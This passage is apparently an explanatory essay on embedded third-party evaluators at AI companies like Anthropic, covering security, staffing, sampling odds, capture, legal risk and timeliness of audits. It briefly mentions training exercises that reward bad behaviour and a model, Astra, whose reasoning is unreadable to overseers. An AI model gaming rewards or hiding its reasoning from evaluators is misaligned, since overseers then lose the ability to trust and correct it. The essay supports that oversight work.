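Charnock and colleagues argue that having evaluators work inside a company can be safer than remote testing, which often requires the company to send access credentials over the internet. On-site evaluators can use the company's computers and leave their notes in the building. They may learn secrets and take them to a competitor, but the company can make them wait before joining one. They may therefore pose less of a risk than the company's own employees, who can sometimes leave for a competitor at once.

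Anthropic still withholds the design of its models because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share this information when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the embedded team's work from colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. The dispute over Astra's unreadable reasoning shows why the restriction on model design could matter.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

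A small team that checks a random sample of training exercises can find common faults, but it will probably miss rare ones, which may be just as dangerous. Suppose 1 in every 100 exercises rewards bad behaviour, and evaluators can recognise such an exercise when they see it. If they check 200 at random, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one. If only 1 in 1,000 is faulty, the chance falls to 18%.

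More staff would help, and in September Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Brundage and colleagues would also let several organisations combine their expertise in one audit. The shortage of experienced evaluators is still likely to last for some time, because hiring people is faster than giving them experience.

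An evaluator may soften its criticism to keep its access or win future work, a problem known as capture. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, which removes one motive for leniency. But AI companies have given it free use of their models, and it still needs their cooperation. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it could have a commercial interest in good relations with developers.

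Both proposals include waiting periods between jobs and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating evaluators, but this worsens the shortage of evaluators because each newcomer has to learn the company's systems. If there aren't enough people to rotate, they suggest having an evaluator's colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings. None of these measures changes who picks the evaluator, so a public body that can accredit and remove auditors would be a stronger safeguard.

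Developers have to vet embedded evaluators, supervise them and make staff available. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to be much larger than this burden, and they note that OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The incident supports their case only if an embedded team would have prevented it, which nobody can know.

The legal risk to companies is harder to dismiss. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and courts might demand evaluators' findings in the same way. While assessments are voluntary, companies that refuse them have an advantage because they avoid this risk. Requiring assessments of all leading developers by law would remove that advantage.

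AI companies change their models, tools and safeguards so often that an audit may be out of date when it is published. METR's November review of Anthropic, for example, covered its models as of mid-July. Continuous access shortens the delay because evaluators can tell the company about a fault as soon as they find it. They can also test models during training, without holding up a release.

The public would still wait for the next report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluations may have little effect if companies ignore the findings when making development decisions. A company that learns of a serious fault in week one can fix it long before the quarterly report, or it can release the model anyway, and the public would find out only afterwards.
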